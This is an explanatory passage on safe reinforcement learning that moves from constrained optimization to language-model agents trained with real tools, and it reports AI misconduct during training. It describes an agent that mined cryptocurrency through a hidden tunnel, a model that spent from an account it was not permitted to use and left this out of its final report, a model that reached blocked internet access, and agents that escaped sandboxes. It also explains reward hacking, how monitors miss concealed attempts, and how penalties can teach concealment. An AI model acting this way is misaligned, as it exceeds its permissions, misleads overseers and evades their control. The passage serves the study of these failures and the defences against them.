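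*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims to keep the worst step within its limit with high probability instead of on average. Like CPO's, its exact update changes the policy very little, so the practical version also uses a trust region, a recovery step and a check on each update. The network that predicts future increases in the maximum is also hard to train, because the maximum may rise only a few times in a 1,000-step episode, so almost every training example is zero.

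### When one violation is catastrophic

A constraint on average cost is hard to enforce when disasters are rare, because the algorithm has to estimate the average from a few episodes. Suppose a policy destroys the robot in one episode out of 1,000. A batch of 30 episodes then has a 97% chance of containing no accident. If it contains none, the estimated cost is zero, so a Lagrangian method lowers its multiplier, and CPO treats the whole budget as available. When an accident does happen, the estimate jumps to one in 30, more than thirty times too high, and the correction comes after the robot is lost. Assigning a higher cost to accidents does not help, because it has no effect on the estimate from a batch without one.

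Thirty episodes without a violation prove little. An algorithm that relies on confidence intervals would need about 3,000 to establish, with 95% confidence, a violation rate of at most one in 1,000, and it would need new evidence each time the policy changed substantially. This is why the log-barrier method needs so many samples and why AlwaysSafe relies on an expert for the safety model.

Average constraints work better when the cost counts warning signs that occur often. The cliff task used a cost for walking near the edge, and cost shaping is a learned version of the same idea. Suppose a rover may spend 25 steps per episode near a crater, and each such step carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a fall. The chance of a fall is then at most 0.25% per episode. The designer could not have measured a risk that small by counting falls in 30 episodes. But over 10,000 training episodes, this limit still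 allows an average of 25 falls. To keep the chance of any fall over those episodes to at most 1%, the rover could spend only one step near the crater in every hundred episodes.

A per-policy budget can be enough protection against harm that adds up gradually, such as wear, energy use or light contact with furniture. If one fall ends the mission, the designer also needs something that acts within the episode, such as a filter or a fallback policy. The budget can then limit how often the agent gets close enough to danger to need that protection.

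## Language-model agents trained with real tools

Researchers have developed most of these methods for machines such as rovers, cars and robot arms. Language models posed less of a problem when they only wrote answers for people to rate, as in the log-barrier experiment, because only evaluators saw the bad answers produced during training. Developers now also train these models as agents that run code and use networks, so their actions during training can affect real systems.

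*Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on an agent named ROME, describes a training system with three parts. One runs the reinforcement learning, another supplies *sandboxes* (isolated environments where the agent's commands run), and the third passes information between the model and its environment. In this kind of training, the model receives a task, such as repairing a program, and writes a command. The sandbox runs it, and the model reads the output before writing the next command. A grader scores the result, and the algorithm makes the actions from high-scoring attempts more likely.

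The model explores because it picks its words partly at random, so repeated attempts at the same task take different courses. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful command, a million attempts of 100 steps each would contain about 100 such commands. In a sealed sandbox, these commands damage only files that the next reset restores, but if the sandbox is connected to outside systems, some may reach a system that the developers cannot reset.

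### Three incidents during training

ROME's developers, a research team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, published their paper on 31 December 2025. BeInCrypto's *AI Agent Went Off-Script, Set Up a Hidden Tunnel, and Mined Crypto* (2026) reports that the agent got past security controls during a routine training exercise and used computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The team reported that nobody had instructed it to do so, and ruled out both a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's restrictions) and a prompt injection (instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads).

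On 26 June 2026, a model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family was training on a task involving a cryptocurrency trading program. It had to install small programs called contracts on a public test network, and each installation cost a fee in the network's tokens, which have no monetary value. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that OpenAI gave the model no funded account and no permission to spend from an account it found by itself. The model tried to get free test tokens, failed, and paid the fee from someone else's account. Its final report did not mention this. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task*, OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September while reviewing the activity of older models.

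OpenAI noticed the next incident much sooner. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access that its training environment was supposed to block, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still running. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in August. The September breach was probably also easier to detect, because the model was not supposed to have any internet access, whereas the June task involved a public network.

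### Exploration or pursuit of a goal

In the technical sense, an agent explores when it tries actions whose value it does not yet know, either at random or to gain information. The incidents partly fit this description, because they happened during training, when the model samples its actions, and nobody had asked ROME to mine anything. On this reading, the agent came upon an unusual course of action much as the rover came upon the loose gravel, and the learning algorithm could then make the agent more or less likely to repeat it.

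The record of the June incident suggests exploitation, the use of what an agent already knows to obtain reward, rather than exploration. After a permitted way of getting tokens failed, the model looked for another. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes its written reasoning, in which it asked whether using the account was ethical and decided that the tokens were "effectively abandoned". It spent them because it already expected the payment to work and needed it to finish the task, not to find out what would happen.

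If violations come from exploration, they should become rarer as the agent learns to avoid them, provided that training penalizes them. If the agent is instead competently pursuing its goal, a more capable agent may find more forbidden ways to reach it. Developers could test which explanation is right as in the Pong experiment, by running the same task many times with learning switched off and less randomness. They would need many runs because a single transcript cannot show how often a model would make the same choice.

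Both readings may also be right at different stages of training. An agent may find a forbidden shortcut by chance, and the reward then makes it a habit. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment on this possibility. Researchers trained one of Anthropic's larger models on 80 real training environments that allowed *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public Claude models behaved as badly.

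The researchers deliberately chose flawed environments, so the experiment shows that reward can produce such behaviour but not that it caused the three incidents. Anthropic reports that environments that allow cheating, or that a model cannot solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. The June task may have become impossible without cheating once the model had failed to obtain free tokens. The model could still have stopped and reported that it had no funds, but a grader that rewards only working contracts would not reward that answer.

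### Where the formal assumptions fail

A Markov decision process needs a defined set of states, or at least variables that describe them, such as position and speed. For an agent that writes commands, the state includes every file, account and service that those commands could affect, and the agent can see only a few of them. The same command may delete a spare copy of a file or the only copy, in situations that look identical to the agent. Without a list of states, a program cannot work backwards from violations to find the recoverable set, as it did for the rover near the cliff.

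The formal methods also need a cost function that covers every kind of harm. One that measured money lost would have assigned the June incident a cost of zero, because the tokens were worthless, even though the model used an account without permission. OpenAI, quoted by Engadget, said that a model can substitute "its own judgment about likely harm" for the owner's permission. A designer could instead assign a cost to every action outside a list of permitted ones, but the list has to cover whatever a task may legitimately require, and the model would have to interpret any vague entry.

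In the corridor, the Lipschitz constant let the rover infer the safety of a new cell from a measurement nearby. No comparable distance exists between commands. The test network in the June incident imitates the real Ethereum network, so a payment can look almost the same on both, though it spends real money only on the real network. If a small change in a setting can turn a harmless action into a serious one, any valid Lipschitz constant is so large that the agent can't infer anything about new actions from its measurements, and it would never leave its safe seed.

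Most of the algorithms also receive the cost immediately after each step, or by the end of the episode. For the June violation, the cost arrived 91 days later. A Lagrangian method would have counted it as zero in every update until then, and might have lowered its multiplier. If the grader checked only the finished program, the reward would have made the behaviour more likely. A learned safety critic would also treat an undiscovered violation as an example of a safe action.

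Developers have some of the prior knowledge that safe exploration requires, from logs, test systems and human overseers, but they lack a way to use it to bound the effects of an untried command.

### Isolation, permissions and stopping a run

A network barrier around the training computers resembles a shield with a very simple model of the environment. It works without analyzing each command, as long as no command can affect anything outside the cluster. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of containment. Sandboxes restrict what the model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and a barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most capable models only if they have no live internet access.

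If three layers each fail once in a hundred attempts and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. An agent that searches for a way out breaks the independence assumption, because it can keep trying each layer and use one weakness to reach the next. OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the barriers before it resumed training on 1 October. According to its statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and reported finding no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from the monitors, which is a much weaker claim than saying no route exists.

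The shield's model does not include unknown flaws in the sandbox, so the shield's guarantee no longer holds once the agent finds one.

Permission limits resemble a filter that masks forbidden actions. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems. Such limits work regardless of the model's goals, but they apply only to access that the developers control. The June agent, for example, used a funded account that OpenAI had not given it.

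Developers monitor these agents and stop suspicious activity instead of using a safety filter. For its test environments, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a suspicious command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It later added a similar classifier to higher-risk training environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring inspects the model's internal activity at every word fragment it generates and passes possible problems to automated investigators. This adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of a problem. It then expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

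A run could therefore continue for about an hour after the first sign of danger. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds would issue about 360 in that time. At that rate, an agent in the September incident would have issued about 108 before a person looked. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but a person or an automated system must first give that instruction.

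Stopping is a better fallback for a language-model agent than for a helicopter in flight, because a program can usually wait without doing harm. It comes close to the emergency stop that MASE assumes, but it cannot recall a message or payment already sent. Developers can also undo what the model has learned by returning to an earlier saved version. Anthropic did this in February 2026, discarding three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after it noticed signs of reward hacking. Returning to an earlier version removes the learned habit but does not reverse any effects on outside systems.

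Penalties are riskier here than with exact filters because a monitor that reads a language model's activity can miss violations. With an exact filter, the agent could avoid a penalty only by proposing safe actions. Suppose a forbidden shortcut earns 5 points, the penalty is 10, and the monitor detects 90% of open attempts but only 40% of concealed ones. An open attempt then loses 4 points on average, while a concealed one gains 1, so training teaches the model to conceal its attempts. Anthropic modified its training classifier to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it.

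Many monitors also rely on the model's written reasoning, which is useful only as long as training does not teach the model to hide its intentions there. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping this reasoning hidden from automated graders. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that misconfigured software had caused some of its runs to train on such reasoning.

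### Pauses and repairs

Both companies have interrupted training to improve these safeguards, though Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that neither has stopped altogether:

| Developer and time | What it paused | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Changes to the environments it uses for reinforcement learning | Ended after about a month |
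| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI, announced in August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold at the time of the announcement |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still on hold |
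| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |

Anthropic's April freeze addressed the quality of its training tasks. The company was producing environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors, and reinstated them only after repairing them. Reviewers had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms. In September, Anthropic said that reducing reward hacking and improving monitoring become harder as models advance.

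The August pauses followed incidents in evaluations rather than in training. OpenAI also had early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Anthropic used the pause to build its training classifier. The environments it still had on hold at the end of August needed either a manual review or an updated classifier.

The September pause was a direct response to the training incident of 20 September. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier that year. One of these could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards,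 but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce a *safety case* before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. The idea comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI would require the argument earlier, while the model is still learning.

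Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, let versions of the model in training attack the sandboxes under supervision, and keep tamper-proof records of the agent's actions. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, any of whom should be able to veto the run. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, since the model may have produced training data or graded other models.

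Unlike the theorems in earlier sections, a safety case requires people to judge whether its evidence is sufficient. For a language model, the developers have to argue that their tests would have revealed the important weaknesses, and a later model may find one that earlier models missed. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model by employees or customers.

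By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a model to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least certain how the model will behave.

As of December 2026, OpenAI is training its most capable models again and refers to the pause as past. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a new proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman. Before a model exceeds a set level of capability, its developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate. This resembles expanding a safe region, but the test is much less exact. For the first level, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, which OpenAI has found to be harder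 with more capable models. The proposal does not settle how anyone would enforce these limits.

Anthropic has delayed the *pretraining* of new advanced models by six weeks. Pretraining is the earlier stage, in which a model learns to predict text and does not yet act through tools. InfoCom, citing the news site TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic described the decision as unrelated to any safety incidents.
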